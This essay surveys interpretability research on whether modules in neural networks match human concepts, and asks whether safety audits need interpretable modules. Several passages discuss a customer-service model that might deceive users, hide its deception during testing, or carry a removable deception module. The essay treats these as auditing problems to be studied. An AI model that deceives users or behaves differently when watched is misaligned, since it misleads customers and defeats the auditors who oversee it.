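If nobody can write an accurate description of a module, it may have no consistent function, or it may have one for which people have no concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different sets of concepts, which partly overlap. They are cautious even about the overlap. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new word, because the familiar one encourages people to assume that the neuron's activity matches human judgements of sentiment in cases nobody has checked. Researchers also like to find familiar concepts in networks, so they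 judge matches too generously.

People can learn some of the concepts they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns linked to particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI could learn the concept and use it. They turned the remaining patterns into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, where most players would capture with a rook and continue on the kingside, AlphaZero moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters found more of the moves it would choose than they had before.

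This shows that people can learn a concept that is missing from human chess. It doesn't show how common such concepts are, since Schut and colleagues had discarded patterns that were hard to teach to another AI. Whether a concept is learnable also depends on the learner, and a plan that world champions can learn from examples might be beyond most players. A similar test for a network module would train people on examples of its behaviour and check whether they can predict what the module does on new inputs, even if they can't yet put the concept into words.

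Hewitt and colleagues call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable". Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien" more strictly, for concepts that affect the model's computation but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. They don't count a machine's concept as alien if it is new to people but can be understood with effort, translation or a good explanation.

Nobody knows whether neural networks use concepts that people cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people with enough time and good tools can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems or, in a weaker form of the conjecture, most of it. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They give no arguments for it and invite others to prove or refute it.

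Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to search for what they call xeno-representations, which are distinctions that a model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. They separate identifying a structure from interpreting it. Researchers might be able to locate a structure, measure when it is active and change the output by altering it, all without being able to state what it represents. A candidate has to meet three conditions:

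- Researchers can find it again across a defined set of contexts.
- Altering it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to describe its meaning give weak or unstable results, although the structure itself is stable.

Their examples are all hypothetical, and their argument that xeno-representations are possible is based on counting. A network with *N* possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways to divide those states into two sets, far more than people could ever describe compactly. But as they acknowledge, almost all of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does, so the argument cannot show that a trained network contains even one xeno-representation.

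The three conditions also cannot distinguish alien concepts from learnable ones. AlphaZero's chess concepts might have met all three before anyone taught them to grandmasters. A failed description shows that people lack the concept now, but even many failures cannot prove that nobody could learn it.

### How a loose translation creates a match

Comparing a module with a concept requires a rule for translating the module's activity into human terms. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formalizes this by starting from a human-readable algorithm with named variables. It divides the network's variables into blocks, one for each of the algorithm's variables and one for the leftovers. A separate map turns the state of each matched block into a value of its variable. For the customer-service model, a map might turn the activity of 400 neurons into "refund requested" or "no refund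 requested". The algorithm is an accurate abstraction if changing a block affects the network the way changing its variable affects the algorithm.

Researchers usually test for a match by running the network on two inputs, replacing part of its internal state in one run with the corresponding part from the other, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Many allow the part to be a blend of many neurons. This requires a further map to define the blend, which they train until the results match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

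A match can be misleading because the map itself can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm matches any network perfectly, under assumptions they consider reasonable. These include that every layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. A complicated map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the network's state and selects a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

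Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. In one task, a sentence mentions Juana and Kristi, Kristi gives something away, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. With a complicated map, transplants gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The maps even worked on test sentences that were not used to train them, but they failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

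The fresh inputs have to differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised. For a refunds module, another random sample from the same file of messages would be too similar. The auditor should freeze the map first, then test it on customers, products and phrasings that were not in its training data. It would also help to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the model. If that map works equally well, the match is not evidence of what the model learned.

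Researchers often allow only linear maps, which just add up activity levels using fixed weights. This rules out lookup tables, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists find linear maps too permissive and others find them unnecessarily restrictive.

Linear maps can also produce a false match that survives held-out tests. Sutter and colleagues looked for the step of carrying the one in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. If the model is adding 27 and 64 and its carry state is replaced with the "no carry" state from 18 + 11, its answer should drop from 91 to 81. They trained a linear map that made such transplants work on held-out problems, but the map had combined two separate directions in the model's activity. One distinguished problems with a carry from those without, and the other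 raised or lowered answers by ten. Ablating both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests the model barely used them for addition, though it may have compensated for the loss. The transplants alone did not reveal this problem, so a claimed match needs an ablation test as well as a test on new inputs.

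## How closely modules in trained networks follow human categories

In the image-recognition networks that Hod and colleagues studied, clusters did not follow image classes. Language models allow a broader test because they do many tasks that people already have names for, such as arithmetic, grammar and guessing how someone feels. Two studies compared the internal structure of language models with categories from cognitive science. One found no alignment, while the other recovered four human domains almost completely.

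### No alignment in Llama 2

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied Llama 2, its chat version and a related model called Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. The modules in this study are whole weight matrices. Each layer has seven: four in the attention part, which moves information between words, and three in the feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately.

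To connect modules with skills, the researchers first had GPT-3.5 read up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and pick the skills that each question requires. It chose from a list of 53 skills, which cognitive scientists group into memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The researchers then pruned the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that mattered least for its questions. A module counts as important for a dataset if many of its weights survive and accuracy hardly changes:

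importance = (1 − change in accuracy) × (share of the module's weights that survive)

To measure the link between each skill and module, the researchers multiplied the module's importance for a dataset by the number of questions in that dataset that need the skill, then added up the results over all datasets. Two skills are close if they have strong links to the same modules. The researchers grouped the skills with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for a grouping with a high modularity score *Q*.

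The groups did not resemble the four human functions. For all three models, the adjusted Rand index stayed close to chance, between about −0.05 and 0.08, however much the researchers pruned. The modules also formed groups, each with its own mix of skills, but these mixes did not follow the four functions.

Bhandari and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. For each group of modules, they picked datasets with a similar mix of skills and trained only the modules in that group. This gave no higher accuracy than training randomly chosen modules, and training every module worked best.

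The fine-tuning result is weak evidence about where skills are located. The random modules were of the same type as the ones they replaced and came from only one or two layers away, so they may have similar functions. The validation sets had 100 questions, too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points. A model may also learn a task by changing a part that did not handle it before, so ablation is a more direct test.

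### A close match in larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used ablation to trace 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists have found that a different network in the human brain supports each domain. Many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the sorting is partly an educated guess.

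Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, Han and colleagues calculated a score:

attribution = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer rises with the neuron's activity. If a neuron has an activity of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4. A neuron scores zero if its activity is the same for both prompts or if the answer doesn't depend on it. The score estimates how much the preference would change if the neuron had its activity from the other prompt, which saves testing a million or more neurons one at a time.

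Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, two tasks would share roughly 460 neurons if they came from the same domain and roughly 120 if they didn't. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from a model with two million would share about two.

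The domains are distinct but not fully separate. Formal reasoning, for example, does not have a single block of neurons, since most of the top neurons for one task are not among the top neurons for another task in the same domain.

Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap, and the clusters agreed well with the four domains (adjusted Rand index 0.78). They had set the number of clusters to four in advance, so the clustering did not determine the number of domains.

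For the ablation test, they took the top neurons for one task and measured how much accuracy on a different task fell without them. The average drop was 25.9 percentage points if both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 if they were not. The results differ a lot between domains:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Drop on other tasks in that domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
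| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs and weighs most heavily in the average. If every domain had equal weight, the average drop would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns is not statistically significant.

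The type of ablation also matters. In this test, Han and colleagues gave each neuron the activity it would have had on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer, rather than switching the neuron off. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried replacing the activity with its average. The drop was then 8.0 points instead of 32.9 within formal reasoning, and 1.8 instead of 14.9 within physical reasoning. Both were still larger than the drops on tasks in other domains. These neurons can evidently change the model's answers, but the model gets most answers right without the information they carry.

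The effect is easier to see in free text. Han and colleagues asked the same model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car, this time switching off the top 5% of neurons for a domain. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they switched off the physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote well-formed sentences with the wrong physics.

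Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce the same clusters without shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, gave an index of 0.39. Similarity in meaning therefore accounts for some of the grouping, but probably not all.

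GPT-2 is a much smaller model that can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. In the same analysis, its neurons separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

### Why the two results differ

The GPT-2 result suggests that differences in the models' ability could explain the gap. Han and colleagues used larger models and kept a task only if the model answered both versions correctly at least 60% of the time. Bhandari and colleagues used older, smaller models, and pruning made them worse. If a model can't do a task, it may have no consistent mechanism for pruning to find. But a model with 7 billion parameters is much more capable than GPT-2, and Han and colleagues did not test one of that size, so ability may explain only part of the gap.

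The size of the parts is probably more important. A weight matrix in Llama 2 contains millions of weights and contributes to almost everything the model does. Han and colleagues looked only at the most influential neurons, and the pattern they found weakened quickly as they included more. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within a domain was 5.4 times the overlap across domains. With the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as large (14.1% against 10.2%). Larger sets overlap more by chance, but Han and colleagues also think the additional neurons are less specialised. A matrix combines specialised neurons with many others, so a study of whole matrices could miss specialisation by domain.

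Attribution with paired prompts also isolates a skill better than pruning does. Both prompts in a pair such as "132 − 129" and "130 − 129" require the model to read numbers and recognise a subtraction. Neurons that do only this have the same activity for both prompts, so they don't contribute to the attribution score. Pruning keeps any weight that helps answer a dataset's questions, including the weights needed to read them.

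Averaging over datasets makes the links between skills and matrices even less informative. Suppose pruning for a billing dataset keeps 80% of matrix A and 60% of matrix B, pruning for a delivery dataset does the reverse, and accuracy does not change. A skill that 50 questions in each dataset require then has a link of 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.6 = 70 to both matrices. Any other skill that is equally common in both datasets also has equal links to the two matrices, however the model uses it. The skills network therefore depends heavily on which skills GPT-3.5 tagged together.

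The human categories may also have been a poor fit. The list of 53 skills includes echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound) and auditory processing speed, neither of which has an obvious counterpart in a model that only reads text. Another classification might have fitted better.

Running both methods on the same model and tasks could test these explanations. The results would still not directly answer the auditor's question, because the two indices describe groups of human-defined items (53 skills in one study and 46 tasks in the other) and do not score a partition of the network's units.

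An auditor can draw only limited conclusions from the 0.78, because Han and colleagues started from tasks that people had designed and looked for the neurons behind each one. Saha and colleagues similarly told their method which two tasks to separate. Han and colleagues' 46 task sets each contained 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons, so together they covered at most 4.6%, and the study left out the attention part of the model. An algorithm that divided the whole network without knowing the tasks might produce quite different modules.

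### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are divided into modules by design. Each layer replaces the usual feed-forward part with many smaller networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Developers build in the experts but don't decide what each one does. Two studies from 2026 found little sign that experts specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry, despite their name.

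In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three mixture-of-experts models questions from 57 academic subjects, grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they listed the experts to which the router gave the most weight. They measured the overlap between two domains' lists as the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts in the two lists combined, and it averaged about 0.87 in each model. Two of the models use eight experts per token. In those models, two lists with seven experts in common would have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains must have shared seven or all eight.

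In each layer, Wang and colleagues identified a "standing committee" of experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains. In the layers they describe in detail, a committee had two to five members out of 64 or 128 experts and received 30% to 70.5% of the routing weight. In a case study of individual words, words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" went repeatedly to committee members, while technical terms were spread over many other experts. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the committee handles grammar and reasoning and the other experts supply specialist knowledge.

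These figures may overstate how much the domains share. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each prompt. If the prompts all ended with the same wording, the router would tend to choose the same experts whatever the subject. The figures come from the exam questions, though Wang and colleagues also analysed ordinary web text.

Wang and colleagues tested one of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, by blocking the committee in a single layer. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model often gave no answer. The committee therefore matters, but they did not compare this with blocking other experts. Removing the experts that carry most of a layer's weight might do similar damage whatever they specialise in.

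Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, studied what individual experts respond to. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate a model's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something people can describe, such as names of diseases. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then grouped descriptions of these features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

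An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if the expert covered a single coherent domain, and into about 16.6 clusters if the features were random. The average was 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 for OLMoE, a smaller model. The features of an expert are therefore somewhat related, but they come from many subjects. For example, one expert responds both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

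Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might produce such combinations. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering, because the expert seldom has to handle both at once. Developers also usually penalise uneven use of the experts during training. If a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router can spread the work evenly only by sending tokens on the same topic to different experts. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't test either.

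An expert that doesn't specialize in a single domain can still be described. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples of text for 45 features per expert and asked it to describe when the router chooses that expert. A second language model used the description to make yes-or-no predictions about new text. The predictions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering "yes" scores 0.26. Predictions from a table of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. In a small check, people agreed with the second model about as often as they agreed with each other.

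These descriptions don't count as a match even where they predict well, because they are long lists of unrelated conditions that grow as the researchers add features.

Some experts look more specialised than they are. Lasy and colleagues mention research in which ablating a small set of experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on or off. This shows only that those experts take part in refusals. They may do many other things as well, so calling them "refusal experts" could mislead an auditor. Similarly, an expert may often be active on Spanish text even though Spanish is a small fraction of the text it processes.

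### Modules for different directions of movement

The clearest match between data-driven modules and human categories comes from much smaller networks. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to move through small grids. In one task, the network had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, in either two or three dimensions. In another, it had to go to the correct one of two keys.

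The researchers gave each neuron a position and penalised each connection by roughly log(1 + distance × |weight|), so training favoured few, short connections. From time to time they also swapped neurons within a layer if this lowered the total penalty. They then ran a version of the Louvain algorithm on the weights, and merged neighbouring modules when this made the modules more isolated and more similar to clusters based on activity. They gave the algorithm no information about directions of movement.

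The modules corresponded to directions of movement. In a three-dimensional network, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a network for the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty on connections, the separation was less even. Disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

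By the time modules appeared, the networks' success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% on the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% on the key task.

The match is less surprising given how the researchers set up the tasks. The network received each object's position as separate coordinates, and its actions were steps along the same axes. To decide whether to move left or right, it mainly needed the horizontal coordinates. The human categories were therefore already present in the inputs and outputs, and the penalty encouraged the network to keep them apart. In the key task, both modules continued to use the input indicating the correct key, however strong the penalty was, because both needed it.

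When Soligo and colleagues trained a network to play Pong, where the player moves along only one axis, they got a single module. They still found a flaw just by looking at which inputs the network used. The few remaining connections showed that it relied on the opponent's position, so it would play badly against an opponent who moved differently.

### When to expect a match

A penalty on connections is not enough to produce recognisable modules. Golechha and colleagues separated the clusters in their networks almost completely, but the clusters specialised no more than ordinary groups of neurons. In the navigation networks, by contrast, each human category had its own inputs and outputs. Language and arithmetic, the domains where Han and colleagues found the strongest separation, are partly like this because each has characteristic prompts and answers.

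Smaller parts should also be easier to match to human concepts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with experts so small that each can push the model's internal state in only one direction. The researchers checked which words each expert makes more likely and found that 15% of the experts specialized in a single concept, such as time, places or money. That is a clearer result than Lasy and colleagues got with ordinary experts, but the other 85% could not be labeled this way. An auditor who uses smaller parts, whether tiny experts or the components that parameter decomposition finds in the weights, will have more parts that match a concept but also many more to examine.

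In the customer-service model, an auditor might reasonably hope to find a few hundred neurons that matter much more for refunds than for delivery dates, since the two topics involve different words and answers. Dividing the whole model into eight modules is much less likely to produce a refunds module.

Deception is a harder case than either topic because it has no vocabulary of its own. "Your parcel left on Monday" can be honest or deceptive depending on when the parcel left and what the model had been told. None of these studies tested for a deception module. Social reasoning, which includes inferring what other people believe, was the closest domain tested, and it showed the weakest separation of the four in the ablation test. Deception, the concept that matters most for the company's claim, may therefore be among the least likely to have its own module.

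## The argument that modules must be interpretable first

If language models are unlikely to have a separate module for deception, an auditor who has to find one may be stuck. Whether auditors do have to find one depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Safety claims use human concepts, such as deception.
2. A fact about a module supports such a claim only if someone can say, in those terms, what the module contributes.
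3. Nobody can say this unless what the module does matches a human concept.
4. Only a module that people understand lets an auditor predict cases that nobody has tested.

The first three premises together imply that a module that matches no human concept cannot support a safety claim. The fourth is a separate reason to want interpretation, because an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the messages customers might send, and understanding the network is supposed to cover the rest.

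Different people hold different parts of this argument. Seth and Sankarapu rely on the first premise when they ask for internal evidence about deception and hidden objectives. *Interpretability as Alignment* comes closest to the second, since it makes human understanding of internal structure a condition for assurance. Barez and colleagues hold a weaker version of the fourth. They want internal analysis for untested inputs but don't assume that everything it finds will match a human concept.

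The third premise underlies a proposal to make models safer by deleting modules. Some alignment researchers have suggested looking for the modules responsible for deception or goal-directed behaviour, setting their weights to zero, and then retraining the model to restore any useful abilities it lost. Developers would not need to know how a deleted module worked, just as neurologists can link a brain region to speech without knowing how the region produces it. But the proposal requires a module that handles deception and little else. If the same weights also support politeness and arithmetic, deleting them would damage the model, and retraining might bring the deception back. A more speculative version would train a model to misbehave in limited ways, hoping that the misbehaviour collects in one module that developers can remove.

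### Interpreting a language model module by module

A more ambitious proposal is to interpret every module of a language model. Developers would first train the model to be modular by adding a penalty for strong connections between modules. A second language model would then describe each module in plain English. People could check the descriptions for signs that the first model was pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

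To compute the penalty, the proposal measures how separate two neurons are by their minimum cut, which is the smallest total connection strength that must be removed to disconnect them. A network with *n* neurons has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, but a Gomory–Hu tree stores all their minimum cuts in *n* − 1 edges. The minimum cut between two neurons equals the strength of the weakest edge on the tree path between them. The four-unit network from the clustering example is already such a tree. Its path runs 2–1–3–4, with strengths 5, 1 and 5, so the minimum cut is 5 between units 1 and 2 but 1 between units 2 and 4.

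The case for the proposal assumes that people can interpret a small network given enough time. A modular network is a collection of small networks with few connections between them, so people could in theory interpret it one piece at a time. If so, a language model probably could too, since language models can already turn comments into code, and turning code into comments should not be much harder.

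However, the modules of a large model are also large. Dividing 8 billion parameters into eight modules leaves a billion in each. Modules of 1,000 parameters might be readable, but there would be 8 million of them, and most of the difficulty would then be in working out how they interact. Separation alone may not make modules readable, since it did not make the clusters that Golechha and colleagues studied more specialised.

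Even eight accurate descriptions might not reveal deception. Suppose one module of the customer-service model looks up when a parcel left, another estimates what the customer already knows, and a third chooses reassuring wording. Each job is harmless, and an honest model needs all three. Together they could still produce "Your parcel left on Monday" when the parcel is in the warehouse and the customer has no way to check. Someone who interprets modules one at a time also needs a way to draw conclusions about the whole model from the descriptions, and the proposal does not include one.

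### Where the human concepts enter

The first premise applies to more than deception. All four kinds of safety claim use human concepts somewhere, such as "refund", "delivery date" or "refusal", because people have no reason to make safety claims about things that don't matter to them. But the premise doesn't establish where in the evidence the concept has to appear.

For a bound on outputs, human concepts can appear in the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do. The claim that the model never offers a refund above the price paid needs a rule for reading the offer and the price from each conversation. People have to write that rule and decide, for example, whether a voucher counts as a refund. Checking a reply then means comparing two numbers. An argument that the offer never exceeds the price could treat a module only as a source of values within certain limits,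 as some formal proofs do. Nobody making that argument would describe what the module contributes in terms of refunds, so the second premise is false as a general rule.

The concept can also enter through a test. Take the module that becomes active for refund requests, dates and closing brackets, which matches no human concept. The auditor replaces its activity with activity from unrelated messages, does this for 10,000 randomly chosen messages, and compares the delivery dates that the model quotes with the original ones. If no date changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the replacement would change the date in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 messages drawn from the same source. (With no changes in *n* random trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.)

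The auditor can now say in human terms that the module makes almost no difference to delivery dates on such messages. That contradicts the third premise. The auditor can say what a module contributes to a particular claim without describing everything the module does.

This method is much less useful for checking the claim that the model does not deceive users, because a model could hide its deception during testing. People would have to supply the concept of deception another way. They could create situations in which they know what the model has been told, label its replies as honest or deceptive, and look for internal activity that distinguishes the two.

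This would require deception to match a distinguishing pattern in the network, but the pattern need not be a single module. It might involve a few neurons in each of the eight modules, much as some of the tasks Saha and colleagues studied were spread over combinations of neurons. An auditor who looked only for a deception module would miss it.

The labelled examples also include only deception that people recognised. The auditor wants to draw a conclusion about deception that people did not recognise, so the pattern has to mean the same thing in both cases. To claim that a trait is absent, the auditor therefore still needs a weaker version of the third premise, that something inside the model matches the trait closely enough for conclusions to carry over to cases that people cannot label.

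### Predicting cases that nobody has tested

The fourth premise is about predicting how the model responds to whole classes of messages, including ones nobody has thought of. An auditor can always find out how it responds to a single new message by running the model on it. Some of the best evidence for the premise comes from a study of a computer chip.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a device whose design engineers already know. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors of the type they studied, as it ran three video games. Engineers describe such a processor in terms of modules like registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds and subtracts them. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether analysing data from the chip would lead to a description like that.

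Clustering part of the wiring diagram found real regularities, such as a group of transistors that keep their state between steps and another that controls access to three registers, but Jonas and Kording concluded that this was nowhere near an explanation of how the processor works. The algorithm also sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.

They then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A smaller number stopped only some of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". A transistor's importance for one game is also a poor guide to its importance for a game that wasn't tested.

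Overlap between activity and a human category was just as misleading. In the study's preprint, Jonas and Kording (2016) plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, much as some neurons in the visual system do. None of the five they present had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The relationship probably arose because the games have stages that differ both in brightness and in what the chip is doing.

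These results partly support the fourth premise. Clustering, ablation and overlap all gave reproducible facts about the chip, but the researchers could not predict from those facts what the chip would do with a new game. Someone who understands registers and adders can work that out from the game's code.

But the same results count against the third premise. The chip does have modules that match human concepts, but these are engineers' concepts rather than the names of games. Looking for the part that runs Donkey Kong would not lead anyone to the adder. An auditor who looks for a module that matches the word "deception" may be making the same mistake, even if the model has modules that a specialist could learn to understand.

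The chip results may not apply directly to neural networks. Single transistors are very small parts, and Jonas and Kording accept that removing larger pieces might roughly separate some functions. They also think ablation would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, which is close to what Han and colleagues did with their paired prompts. A chip also depends far more on its individual parts than most trained networks do.

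The study also shows that exact prediction does not require understanding. The reconstructed wiring diagram was accurate enough to run the games in simulation, so anyone could use it to predict what the chip would do next without knowing what a register is. However, each simulation covers only one case.

Evidence against the fourth premise comes from brain imaging, where researchers have compared expert categories with data-driven ones. In a 2021 study, neuroscientists collected 18,155 articles that reported the locations of brain activity. An algorithm grouped brain structures by which of about 1,700 terms for mental functions, such as "fear" or "face", tended to appear in articles reporting activity in those structures. It then chose the terms that best represented each group and settled on six groups, the number that gave the best predictions.

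The researchers compared these six domains with two expert-made frameworks: the Research Domain Criteria, which organise psychiatric research around basic brain functions, and the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. They fitted a statistical model for each framework and tested it on 1,816 held-out articles. The data-driven domains were better at predicting the brain structures reported in an article from the terms it used. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their advantage was between 0.02 and 0.05 over the Research Domain Criteria and between 0.06 and 0.09 over the diagnostic manual. The advantage over the Research Domain Criteria was less certain when the researchers used a neural network to predict terms from brain structures.

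So categories that experts have understood and used for years can predict new data slightly worse than categories that an algorithm finds. Similarly, a partition of a network into familiar functions may not be the one that generalises best. Expert frameworks can be tested against data, and Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025) applied another data-driven method to the same criteria in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the Research Domain Criteria framework*.

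The brain map still relied on human concepts. People supplied the list of terms, and the researchers named each domain after its most central term, such as "memory" or "reward". The algorithm set only the boundaries between domains. The test articles were also a random sample of the same literature, so the study shows that the domains hold up in more data of the same kind, but an auditor often needs to know what a model will do in conditions unlike those of the test.

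The word "only" therefore makes the fourth premise too strong. Without interpreting any module, auditors can use random sampling to support predictions about new messages from the same source, or use a proof to cover every input in a stated range. Neither method helps much when conditions change in ways nobody specified. Understanding the modules should be an advantage in those cases, although a wrong label can still lead to confident errors, as with the module that seemed to handle refunds but actually copied order numbers.

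### What the decision-maker has to understand

Another argument for interpretation is based on responsibility. Someone has to approve a network's release and answer for it afterwards, and it seems wrong for that person not to understand what they are approving, even if the evidence for the safety claim is sound.

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, bases this requirement on a principle from British nuclear regulation that decision-makers should understand the relevant risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it. In his view, safety cases were originally meant to demonstrate and communicate that understanding, but they are in danger of losing this purpose because software can now produce documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them. People are bad at noticing the problem because they tend to believe they understand a complicated system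 until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

Bloomfield argues that understanding is still needed after a mathematical proof, because someone has to judge whether the mathematical model fits the real system, whether the proved property is the right one, and how far to trust the tools that produced the proof. In the refund example, a proof that no offer exceeds the price paid would give little assurance if the rule for reading offers left out vouchers.

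Bloomfield wants people to understand the system's behaviour, the evidence, the assumptions, the risks and the remaining uncertainty, none of which requires understanding its modules. He takes his account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that understanding a topic means being able to use what one knows about it, and that simplifications can help even when they are not strictly true. On this account, more detail can make understanding worse. A decision-maker who reads 400 conditions describing a module's activity may understand the decision less well than one who knows a single relevant test result.

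Elgin's idea also gives a sensible way to treat module labels. If a module labelled "refunds" sometimes reacts to other things, the label might still be true enough for planning which tests to run, but not for supporting a claim that depends on the module doing nothing else. The decision-maker has to know how the safety case uses the label.

Barrett and colleagues turn the account into a list of four things the decision-maker should understand: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. These requirements are demanding, but someone could meet them with eight unnamed modules. For example, the decision-maker could explain why a test on a module supports the claim about delivery dates,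 and challenge it by asking how many partitions the auditor had tried.

The case would be different if the safety argument included the claim that "module 3 plays no part in deception" and nobody could say what would count as playing a part. Deferring to an expert would not help the decision-maker, because no expert would understand the claim either. Someone has to understand the link between the module and the claim. For some claims that link is a simple test, and for others understanding it may require interpreting the module.

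Responsibility may be a better reason to interpret modules after something has gone wrong. If the customer-service model starts to invent delivery dates, the company cannot learn what changed or how to repair the model from an earlier test that found no effect. An investigator who knows what the modules do has a better place to start. This is a reason to want interpretable modules eventually, but it does not show that evidence from uninterpreted modules is invalid when the company decides whether to release the model.

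### How aviation traces code to requirements

Aviation has long had a rule that resembles the demand for interpretable modules. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, developers have to trace code to a requirement that people wrote. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that developers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones, each detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement it implements.

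Tracing requirements to code reveals any requirement that has no code, probably because the programmers forgot it. Tracing code back to requirements reveals code that serves none of them, which may be unnecessary or may do something nobody wanted. An auditor who wants a stated purpose for every module of a neural network hopes for the same protection against unwanted functions.

A trained network has nothing that corresponds to low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this follows from why engineers use networks. If engineers could break the problem into precisely described sub-problems, they could program each one by hand. They use networks for tasks such as recognising pedestrians because decades of attempts to program a solution by hand worked less well.

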